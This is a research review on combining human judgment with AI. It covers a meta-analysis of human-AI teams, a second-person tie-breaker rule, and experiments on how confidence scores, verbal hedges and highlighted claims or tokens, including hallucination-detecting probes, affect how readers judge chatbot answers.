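In most research on combining people and AI, people make the final decision after receiving the AI's input, rather than cases being routed to one or the other. This was true of more than 95% of the systems in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

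They measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A positive value means the combination did better:

| Combination compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| The better, where people beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The better, where the AI beat people | −0.54 |

People usually do better at a task with AI advice than without it. Leaving the decision to whichever is more accurate alone, people or the AI, would usually work even better, unless people are the more accurate ones.

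One set of experiments used the same design for two tasks on which the AI was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with AI advice, still below the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with AI advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. If so, the gains from giving people AI advice will shrink as models overtake people on more tasks.

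Results varied widely around the average, and most of the experiments predate today's chatbots. The analysis also provides little evidence about routing, because only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (+0.22), but with so few experiments, it could be due to chance.

### A second person as tie-breaker

If people handle AI advice badly, one solution is not to show it to them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a rule that needs no confidence scores or training items. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer.

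They applied the rule to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and recognizing faked videos. For each case, they worked out what every possible pair of people would have decided. The rule was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points overall. It requires a second opinion in 20% to 49% of cases.

That comparison is with people who had advice, and not with the better of people and AI alone. A formula in the paper shows when the rule can also beat the AI. Let h be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI, and assume that their errors are independent:

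accuracy = h × a + h² × (1 − a) + h × (1 − h) × a

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where both people are right and the AI is wrong, and where the AI and the second person are right but the first person is wrong. With some rearranging, the rule beats the AI alone if

(h ÷ (1 − h))² > a ÷ (1 − a)

An AI that is right 90% of the time has 9 to 1 odds of being right. For the combination to beat the AI alone, people then need odds better than 3 to 1, which means an accuracy above 75%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, 67% is enough. The real requirement is higher because people and AI tend to make some of the same errors.

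On the hotel reviews in Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, hardly better than guessing. Showing people the AI's verdict and accuracy beat the tie-breaker rule there by 6 points, because it encouraged them to follow the much more accurate AI.

As a way to catch a model's errors, the rule has a more basic weakness. It keeps a right answer from the AI if either person agrees with it, but overturns a wrong one only if both people get the case right. When a person and the AI disagreed and the AI was right, tie-breakers sided with it 71% of the time, while people given its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, tie-breakers rejected its answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people given its advice.

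The rule did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. Where the AI was wrong, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than one person working alone. A hospital that wants the most accurate diagnoses overall might still prefer the rule, but a team looking for the AI's mistakes would do better to have someone review every case without seeing the AI's answer.

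## What happens when readers see a confidence score for the whole answer?

A designer can show chatbot users how confident the model is, since they have to see the answer and rules that hide it don't help. Steyvers and colleagues' estimates suggest that wording matched to the model's confidence helps readers notice errors, but a displayed score can also make an error more convincing. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) gives an example in which a model, asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, named Geoffrey Hinton, a famous AI researcher, with 93% confidence. The right answer was Michio Sugeno. A reader who sees "93%" has less reason to check the answer than one who sees only the name.

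### Percentages, labels, hedges and sources

The largest experiment on such displays comes from Warren and colleagues, who also ran the survey on how people check chatbot answers. In June 2025 they showed 5,151 US adults one screenshot each of a chat about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as watering the plant every day or starting the drug at five times the usual dose. The reply carried either no mark or one of five kinds:

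| Display | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 85% | 30% |
| Label under the reply | High | Low |
| The same label in a more prominent chat bubble | High | Low |
| Source icons with a worded comment | "Plant experts agree" | Few sources give these instructions, so double-check |
| Source icons alone | No confidence level | No confidence level |

People rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 before they learned whether it was right. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55, even lower than the 0.59 or so in Steyvers and colleagues' study. This may be partly because each person rated only one answer, so differences between generous and strict raters add noise.

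The confidence marks affected readers' ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. Readers gave answers marked high an average of 3.77 and those marked low 3.62, and the marks had no detectably different effect on right and wrong answers. If the two effects add up, readers would rate a wrong answer marked high (about 3.69) almost the same as a right answer marked low (about 3.70). On average, readers placed even the answers marked low on the "accurate" side of the scale.

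Warren and colleagues assigned the marks independently of whether the answer was right. The experiment therefore measures how much a mark influences readers, not how much they would benefit from a mark that was usually correct. It also compares high marks with low ones, so it doesn't show whether the high marks raised the ratings or the low marks reduced them.

The form of the display mattered little. Labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages, and no form stood out on perceived accuracy. People felt best equipped to judge an answer when they saw sources with a written comment, but the comment was no more likely to be favorable when the answer was right than when it was wrong. How well informed people feel is therefore a poor test of whether a display works.

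The participants looked at a static picture and had nothing to decide, so the marks may have seemed less important than they would in a real conversation. Someone about to take the drug would have more reason to notice "low confidence".

### What "85% confident" means to readers

Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of these displays. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage would mean. An "85% confident" mark could be taken in at least four ways:

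- The answer has an 85% chance of being right.
- 85% of the answer is accurate.
- 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites.
- The system has already checked the answer, so the reader doesn't need to.

Several people switched between meanings during the same interview. These meanings lead to different behavior. Readers who take the first meaning expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong, which is a good reason to check a drug dose. Checking seems like a waste of time to readers who take the last meaning, and the score would mislead them even if it were perfectly calibrated.

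Most of the eight interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, but participants in the experiment trusted percentages least. One interviewee used the score to judge "how much research I should put in myself", which is probably the most useful way to read it. Others wanted an explanation of where the number came from, or sources to go with it.

The May 2025 survey of 1,000 people found a similar gap between interest and use. Knowing when a chatbot is unsure was important to 79% of them for health questions, 77% for legal ones and 59% for everyday ones. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways they checked an answer.

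### After a confident mistake

Users may also lose some trust in the chatbot when a wrong answer has a high score. One interviewee said that after such a mistake, "I would probably not use AI again". Most interviewees found a low score on a right answer confusing but acceptable.

In the experiment, people rated their trust again after learning whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen a high confidence score and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low one. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that chatbots should lean toward cautious scores.

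The evidence for that advice is modest, though the advice may be sound. People who had seen a high score probably began with more trust, so their trust had more room to drop. Once people knew whether the answer was correct, the kind of display no longer had a detectable effect on their trust, while the correctness of the answer had a very large one (1.9 standard deviations). In everyday use, many people never find out whether an answer was correct, so a misplaced high score doesn't reduce their trust in the chatbot.

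### "I'm not sure, but..."

Hedges in words have a longer history than percentages in chatbots, and people can respond strongly to them. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
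| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" inspired less reliance than "I believe", so a designer can't guess the effect of a phrase from how strong it sounds.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on longer answers. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions whose answers most of them were unlikely to know. They could use any resources they liked, and three of the four groups also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with links to sources. Half of these answers were wrong. For one of the three groups, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Kim and colleagues chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

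| Participants' accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 78% | 65% |
| AI answers, never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| Group with some hedges, answer without a hedge | 92% | 44% |
| Group with some hedges, answer with a hedge | 89% | 52% |

Overall accuracy was 72.8% in the group with hedges and 63.9% in the group without. With an impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but"), accuracy was 67.9%, which was not a statistically clear improvement over the group without hedges.

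The random hedge may have helped mostly by leading people to do some of the checking that the AI's answers had discouraged. Participants in the "I'm not sure" group said they had used their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Among people who saw no AI answers, 93% searched, and they had the highest accuracy (74.2%).

The benefit also depended on the AI being wrong half the time. Compared with unhedged answers in the same group, a hedge raised accuracy by about 8 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 where the AI was right. On those figures, hedging at random would stop raising overall accuracy once the AI was right about 74% of the time, and an AI more accurate than that would have to hedge selectively.

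Most participants understood the hedge roughly as intended. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people who had seen hedges said that it couldn't answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human, which gives them less reason to check the answer. The "I'm not sure" group was less willing to use the system in future, averaging 2.9 out of 5 compared with 3.3 in the group without hedges.

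### Real scores

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tested what happens when the score comes from the model and, unlike random marks, is informative about the answer. Each of 1,161 people answered ten yes-or-no reasoning questions and estimated their chance of being right, with payments that rewarded honest estimates. Before they could revise their answers and estimates, one group saw nothing new, another saw the answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and a third saw that answer with the model's stated confidence.

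| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Own confidence before | Own confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 69.2% |
| Model's answer | 63.0% | 69.0% | 66.7% | 77.7% |
| Answer and confidence | 62.4% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 84.5% |

Seeing the model's answer made people more accurate. Adding the confidence score didn't improve their accuracy by a statistically clear amount, but it made them considerably more confident in their own answers. By the end, confidence was about 15 points higher than accuracy in the group that saw both, compared with 9 points in the group that saw only the answer.

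The scores helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the model's confidence was above 90%, its answer was right about 78% of the time. At 90% or below, it was right about 51% of the time, which is close to chance on a yes-or-no question. Flagging every answer with a score of 90% or lower would have caught about 56% of the errors, but it would also have flagged about 27% of the right answers.

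People were 69.9% accurate, but they would have reached about 72% if they had kept their own answer whenever the score was 90% or lower and taken the model's whenever it was higher. The scores also gave them new information, because the models' confidence was almost unrelated to their own (a correlation of 0.08).

Low scores in this experiment were misleading because they were poorly calibrated. They were usually between 80% and 90%, and a reader has no way of knowing that at "85%" this model is right only about half the time on this kind of question. For answers with low scores, seeing the model's answer lowered people's accuracy by about 3 points, whether or not they also saw the score. It also raised their overconfidence, by 13 points without the score and 16 points with it.

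Seeing an AI's confidence may also change how confident people are in themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict incomes alone, then with an AI that displayed its confidence, and then alone again. People's confidence in their own predictions moved toward the AI's and stayed closer to it after the AI was gone. Telling them after each prediction whether they were right weakened the effect. The AI was not a chatbot, but if the confidence of a chatbot's readers moved toward the model's in the same way, it would be less useful for deciding when to trust the reader instead.

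A score doesn't always make people surer of themselves. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group of 48, who also saw the model's own estimate of its uncertainty as a red bar, were slightly less confident in their final answers than 48 people who saw no score (4.09 against 4.25 out of 5). This may differ from Sun and colleagues' result because a red bar labeled as uncertainty looks like a warning, while "95%" looks like an endorsement, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

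Accuracy was 61.7% with the confidence bar and 65.7% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People accepted 55% of the wrong answers with the bar and 52% without. More encouragingly, people who saw the bar reported searching the internet more often when the model was wrong (51%) than when it was right (40%). The group without a score showed no clear difference, but nobody tested whether the two groups differed in this respect. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not pick answers whose scores were good, and they suspect that the model's overconfidence is one reason the bar didn't help.

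### Learning to read a score

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested 200 people with artificial confidence scores that were nearly perfect. Each person saw an AI's judgment about which color had the most dots in an animation, saw the AI's confidence, and had to say whether the AI was right. Each color actually had the same number of dots, so only the score could help. The AI was right half the time, and someone who used the scores ideally could have judged it correctly 97% of the time. That corresponds to an AUROC above 0.99, far better than the stated confidence of any chatbot described so far.

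People started out poorly even with this signal, but they learned quickly because they found out after every judgment whether the AI had been right:

| Kind of score | Accuracy, first 10 judgments | Accuracy, last 10 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Centered on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when the AI is right) | 42% | 69% |

When the scores were too high, people at first judged 62% of the AI's wrong answers to be correct, but by the end only 19%. They had learned to discount the score, as Sun and colleagues' participants would have needed to do with "85%". Reversed scores were much harder to adjust to, and 44% of the people who saw them never did clearly better than chance.

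A poorly calibrated confidence score can still become useful if it usually ranks correct answers above wrong ones and readers find out often enough which answers were wrong. Chatbot users rarely find this out, so someone would have to correct the score before they see it.

### How much a score can help

A simple calculation shows why informative scores have helped so little. Suppose that a reader has no other way of checking, and that a low mark affects right and wrong answers equally, as it seemed to in Warren and colleagues' experiment. Then

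gain = (h − f) × m

Here h is the share of wrong answers marked low-confidence, and f is the share of right answers marked low-confidence. The term m is how much more often readers reject an answer marked low-confidence than the same answer marked high-confidence. The gain is the increase in the difference between readers' own hit rate and their false-alarm rate.

With random marks, h and f are equal and the gain is zero. For the models in Sun and colleagues' experiment, h − f was about 0.56 − 0.27 = 0.29. Hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment made people reject an answer 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the wording. At the higher figure, the gain would be 0.29 × 0.14 ≈ 0.04, or four percentage points, which would probably be too small to detect in an experiment with 48 people in each group. Even a perfect score would bring a gain of only 14 points if readers reacted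 no more strongly than they did to those hedges.

Readers often underreact to a confidence score. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time and then saw its answers. Their accuracy rose to only 49.8%. Copying the AI would have brought them to about 76% if its record held up. People who were surer of their first answer were less likely to switch. The 76% figure described the AI's overall accuracy, not its confidence in each answer, but readers could ignore a score for a single answer in the same way.

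Reacting more strongly to a confidence score doesn't necessarily help readers make better decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier work in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when the scores were similar. About 22% of the answers that Sun and colleagues' models gave with more than 90% confidence were wrong, and a reader who follows the score will accept all of these wrong answers.

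The formula leaves out what a reader learns by checking. A low mark can prompt a search that turns up information neither the reader nor the model had, which is probably how Kim and colleagues' random hedges raised accuracy. "Check this one" is therefore a more promising message than "this is 60% likely to be true", provided checking is easy and the marks are rare enough for people to act on them.

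### What chatbots show

Major chatbots warn users that they can make mistakes, as Villavicencio and colleagues note, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often link to sources. The warning is the same for every answer, so h and f in the formula are both 100% and the gain is zero. The warning may make people more careful overall, but it can't direct their attention to the answers that need checking. Links give readers something to check, but several of Warren and colleagues' interviewees doubted they would take the time, and one had followed links to websites that didn't exist.

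A company that wanted to display a score would first need a good one, and asking the model for it may not be enough. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models' confidence again hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. Presenting the answer as the user's before asking for a score might therefore remove some of the overconfidence, but it would not necessarily make the score better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

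*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) advises against presenting the confidence a model expresses in words as a probability unless someone has validated it for that task and setting. This condition is hard to meet for a general chatbot, because users may ask it about houseplants, physics problems and drug doses.

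## Do flags on single claims or words help readers of long answers?

Flags on single claims can help readers of long answers if most of the flags are right and readers have a source to check. In three experiments, marking words to which the model assigned a low probability did not make people clearly more accurate, though such marks are much easier to produce.

A single confidence score works poorly for long answers because they mix true and false claims. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so a perfectly calibrated score for the whole answer would be 36%, even though it contains only one error on average. Readers would know that a mistake was likely but not where it was, and if they rejected the whole answer, they would lose about 19 true claims.

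In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), programmers saw a design with one score for a whole piece of code, and most disliked it. One said that if the code isn't 100% correct, "we still need to debug it".

### From a long answer to marked claims

Suppose a chatbot describes the small-town library like this: "The library opened in 1912. It soon became a favorite meeting place for local families." The second sentence is true, but the library opened in 1909. A claim-level system could flag the error in four steps:

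1. Split the text into claims that can each be true or false. Here they are that the library opened in 1912 and that families liked to meet there. A language model usually does the splitting.
2. Score each claim by sampling, by searching for evidence or with a probe.
3. Choose a threshold and flag every claim that scores below it.
4. Find the words that each flagged claim came from and mark them, for instance with a colored background.

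The second step could use sampling, as Farquhar and colleagues did with biographies written by GPT-4, but sampling would miss the error if the model generated 1912 every time. An evidence search would catch it if a page on the town's history had the right year. A probe would catch it only if the model's activations at "1912" differed from those for true dates.

Searching for evidence is thorough but slow. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that one sentence can yield tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and further model calls. The fourth step, matching each claim to specific words in the answer, can also go wrong, because a model that splits text into claims usually rewords it, and the new wording may not match the original.

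### Improbable words and false claims

Many displays skip the splitting and mark single words that had a low token probability. This saves time, but an improbable word need not be part of a false claim. The model might have given these probabilities to two words in the library answer:

| Word | Token probability | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 0.92 | No |
| favorite | 0.20 | Yes |

"Favorite" has a low probability because "popular", "regular" and "beloved" would have fitted just as well. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) marked tokens pink if their log probability was below −0.5 (a probability of about 0.61) and red if it was below −1 (about 0.37). Their rule would mark "favorite" in red and leave the wrong year unmarked. Semantic entropy avoids this mistake by grouping answers by meaning, but a single word's probability involves no such grouping.

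The same thing happens in computer code, where a programmer can give a new variable almost any name. In one of Vasconcelos and colleagues' tasks, deleting a stray "0" was enough to make the code pass its tests. The marks for improbable tokens appeared on correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", but not on the "0".

### Invented names and dates

Obeso and colleagues wanted to flag errors while the model is still writing, so they couldn't wait for finished sentences or search results. They trained probes to detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations that don't exist or don't belong. Entities are easier to mark than claims because they have a clear beginning and end in the text.

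To get training examples, the researchers had open models write long answers on subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each entity and labeled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as invented. These labels contain mistakes. In a test on Wikipedia passages with 904 planted errors, the labeling process caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

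The probe is a logistic regression like the ones described earlier, but it gives every token its own probability of belonging to an invented entity. The highest one becomes the entity's score:

entity score = max(p₁, p₂, …, p_k)

In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last token, "02", is wrong. If the four tokens score 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80, the entity scores 0.80, while an average would give 0.25 and hide the error. A stronger version, which the researchers call a LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model itself. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

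| AUROC | General long answers | Medical long answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage was largest on long answers. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the invented entities in general long answers, compared with 65% for the simple probe and 39% for semantic entropy. The true figures could differ somewhat, because the test labels came from the same imperfect process as the training labels.

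Probes trained only on trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, and adding more trivia examples did not eliminate the difference. When probes trained on long answers were tested on trivia, they scored less than 0.05 below probes trained on trivia.

Probes also worked on text from other models, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. This supports the idea of using an open model to look for errors in a closed model's answer, although the experiment covered only open models. Errors from larger models were harder to detect, possibly because a smaller model doesn't contain the information needed to detect them.

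Other researchers have built on this approach. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the logistic regression with a small neural network and reports better detection. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses two probes, one to find where an entity begins and ends and another to detect whether it is invented.

Some errors contain no invented entity. "Alexander Fleming discovered insulin" names a real person and a real substance, but the connection between them is false. Obeso and colleagues say that their method may miss such errors and isn't reliable enough for everyday products. When they used it to stop Llama from giving doubtful answers to short factual questions, Llama made meaningfully fewer errors but also lost about half of its right answers.

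The probes were evaluated against labels but weren't tested with readers. A flag on an invented date helps only if the reader notices it and responds sensibly.

### Word marks and step marks on medical answers

Villavicencio and colleagues tested how readers respond to marks at different levels of detail, in a larger study that included the experiment with the red confidence bar. They randomly assigned 192 people to four groups of 48. Everyone answered the same eight medical questions and saw the model's answers, four of which were wrong. Participants in all groups could follow the links in the answer or search the web.

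One group saw no score and another saw the bar for the whole answer. The third group saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and arguments for or against it, each with the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. The fourth group saw every word shaded red, with darker shades for words with lower token probabilities. They could point at a word to see its exact score, or raise the threshold to make fewer words stand out.

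| | No score | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Final answer right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

No display improved accuracy, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The word marks made people agree with the model more often, whereas a warning should make them agree less often when the model is wrong half the time.

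People who saw the step diagram checked answers less often. They clicked a link for 32% of the answers, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. One participant skipped checking because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself.

Less checking isn't always bad. People who saw the diagram used search to check 16% of the right answers and 34% of the wrong ones, so they may have skipped mostly searches they didn't need. But they also seem to have clicked fewer links for wrong answers, and their accuracy did not rise.

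The researchers did not select the scores for quality and checked only that the three displays didn't obviously contradict each other, so the experiment provides little evidence about how accurate marks would affect readers. It also can't fully separate the effect of the level of detail from that of the type of score, because the word marks came from token probabilities and the others from the model's stated confidence.

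Participants disagreed about the word marks. Some used them as an "attention guide", while others called them "visual noise".

### More caution without better judgment

Bo and colleagues also marked improbable words, but their marks made people more cautious. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was right half the time. Some people saw the advice with improbable words marked, some saw it with a general reminder to verify it, and others saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

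Rejecting the model's answer can again count as a flag. These are the rates for Villavicencio and colleagues' medical questions and for Bo and colleagues' logic questions, where only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer count:

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, no score | 48% | 17% | 31 |
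| Medical questions, step marks | 48% | 18% | 30 |
| Medical questions, word marks | 43% | 11% | 31 |
| Logic questions, plain advice | 44% | 34% | 10 |
| Logic questions, word marks | 62% | 48% | 14 |
| Logic questions, general reminder | 56% | 29% | 27 |

In both experiments, the word marks moved the rejection rates for right and wrong answers in the same direction. On the medical questions, people rejected both less often. On the logic questions, they rejected wrong advice more often and apparently right advice too, although the second change was not statistically clear. The marks had little or no effect on how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

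The studies may have found opposite results because their displays differed. Bo and colleagues marked only words below a threshold and labeled them as uncertain, while the other display shaded the whole answer and let people reduce the marking. A page with only a few dark words might look reassuring. Neither study tested this explanation.

The marks had other drawbacks on the logic questions. People who saw them gained more confidence after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. They also spent longer on the advice and found it less accurate and less helpful than people who saw it without marks. On the bean question, the marks made people less willing to adopt good estimates in full.

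On the logic questions, the general reminder worked better than the word marks. It was the only one of the three changes that improved the balance between following right and wrong advice.

That result deserves little weight because it comes from two questions and did not recur with the beans. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on how people handle AI errors and found weak and mixed evidence for general warnings.

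### Marks that point to real errors

Vasconcelos and colleagues compared marks on improbable tokens with marks on code that programmers would probably need to change. To create the second kind, they had six programmers correct each piece of code, then marked every token that at least four had edited. They set the threshold for improbable tokens so that both methods marked about the same amount of text.

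Thirty other programmers then corrected three faulty pieces of code from OpenAI's Codex model, each with a different display and a limit of ten minutes:

| | No marks | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Reached the time limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

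Programmers were clearly faster with the edit marks than with the marks on improbable tokens, and they added less code than they did without marks. They also passed the largest share of tests with the edit marks, but with 30 people that difference could be due to chance.

Programmers also responded differently to the two kinds of marks. Without marks, they left unchanged 53.5% of the tokens that the edit marks would have covered. With the edit marks, they left only 35.3% unchanged. For improbable tokens, the share fell only from 76.8% to 73.9%. One participant said there were so many marks on improbable tokens that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

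The edit marks were close to an answer key because they came from people who had already corrected the same code, and no tool would have that information for new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a company could instead learn from records of how programmers edit its suggestions. The marks also gave no reason or correction, and some participants didn't know whether to delete a marked token or add something to it.

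Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, found a clearer gain in accuracy with marks on whole sentences. Twelve people each read 80 answers about fictional companies' internal documents. They had five minutes per answer to complete three quiz questions and could open the documents at any time. The researchers had planted up to two errors in each answer, one that contradicted the documents and one that the documents didn't support.

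GPT-5 compared every sentence with the documents and flagged the doubtful ones. Each person used four displays, with different answers for each:

| Display | Quiz answers right |
|---|---|
| No marks | 78.1% |
| Doubtful sentences in one color | 84.4% |
| Separate colors for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colors and a written explanation | 86.9% |

Accuracy was clearly higher with any of the three kinds of marks than with no marks, but the differences among the three were too small to establish which was best. Participants tended to rank displays with more information as more useful, so their preferences did not match the accuracy results.

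The explanations may have replaced some checking. People opened the documents about 12 times per 20 answers with the two colors alone and about 9 times when explanations were added. The evidence for this difference is weak, but the difference resembles what happened with the step diagram on the medical questions. Some participants said explanations saved effort or let them answer at once.

These marks were unusually accurate. GPT-5 flagged all 104 sentences with planted errors and only 19 of the 501 others. It had the right documents and had written the material itself, so real answers with natural errors would probably be harder to mark accurately.

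Kamei and colleagues then tested what happens when the marks are wrong. The same 12 people read 20 more answers with separate colors, but the researchers had flipped the labels in half of them. Participants got 78.6% of the quiz questions right with flipped labels and 90.0% with the original ones. The score with flipped labels was about the same as with no marks, which suggests that wrong marks can cancel the benefit. But this test always came last and the two halves used different answers, so fatigue or harder questions could explain some of the drop.

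### Preferences, trust and hidden text

Several other studies measured what readers like or trust, but not whether they find more errors. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 208 people in total. In the first, 104 IBM employees saw an answer about which films Beyoncé had appeared in, along with a source text. About half of the answer was wrong. The researchers scored each part by hand and showed the scores as colors or numbers, for either single terms or whole phrases.

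People preferred the version that colored every phrase on a scale from red to green. They also said it made the answer easier to check than plain text. Marking only the doubtful parts was less popular, even though it puts fewer colors on the page.

An earlier report on this work, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), found that all six designs raised trust in the model. People who had first thought the answer inaccurate trusted the model more after seeing the scores, and people who had thought it accurate trusted it less. More trust was reasonable even though half the answer was wrong, because the question was about the AI system, and a system that correctly marks its own mistakes deserves more trust than one that doesn't. The experiment can't show whether people would keep that trust when the scores were wrong.

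A system could also act on its own flags and hide the doubtful text. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, gave the example "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950", where the second half is doubtful. They compared five versions:

- The plain sentence
- A highlight on the doubtful part
- A highlight on the reliable part
- The doubtful part removed: "He studied architecture [..]"
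- The doubtful part made vague: "He studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s"

In an experiment with 148 people, participants trusted answers more when the doubtful part was removed or made vague than they trusted the other versions, and they thought the answers were just as good. A vaguer claim is also more often true. For example, "The library opened in the early twentieth century" is right whether the year was 1909 or 1912.

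But human annotators had decided which facts were wrong, and the researchers had corrected the vague sentences by hand. An automated system would make mistakes at both steps. If it used Obeso and colleagues' best probe at a 10% false-alarm rate, it would remove or make vague one in ten true details in a long answer and leave more than a quarter of the invented ones in place. Readers could no longer check the details it removed.

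Highlights on reliable text carry a different risk, as they may lead readers to accept wrong answers. *HoT* (2025) warns of this in its own method, which has a model mark the facts in a question that its answer relies on. As a possible remedy, it had a second model rate how well each mark was justified. The second model gave low ratings to only 13.8% of the marks in wrong answers, compared with 6.0% of those in right ones.

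### Why some marks help

The formula for whole-answer scores, gain = (h − f) × m, explains much of the pattern. For claims, h is the share of false claims that are marked, f is the share of true claims that are marked, and m is how much more often readers reject a claim because it is marked.

The value of h − f was 0.96 (1.00 − 0.04) for Kamei and colleagues' marks, 0.62 (0.72 − 0.10) for Obeso and colleagues' best probe on general long answers, and only 0.29 for the stated confidence in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Nobody reported h or f for the word marks on the medical and logic questions, but token probability is a poor guide to false claims in long text, and the marks also fall on harmless words like "favorite".

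The term m also depends on the marks. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment, a mark made programmers 18 percentage points more likely to change a token if other programmers had needed to edit it, but only 3 points more likely if the token was merely improbable. People apparently looked at the marked code and acted when they could see a problem. A designer can't make up for inaccurate marks with brighter colors, because readers may learn to ignore the marks.

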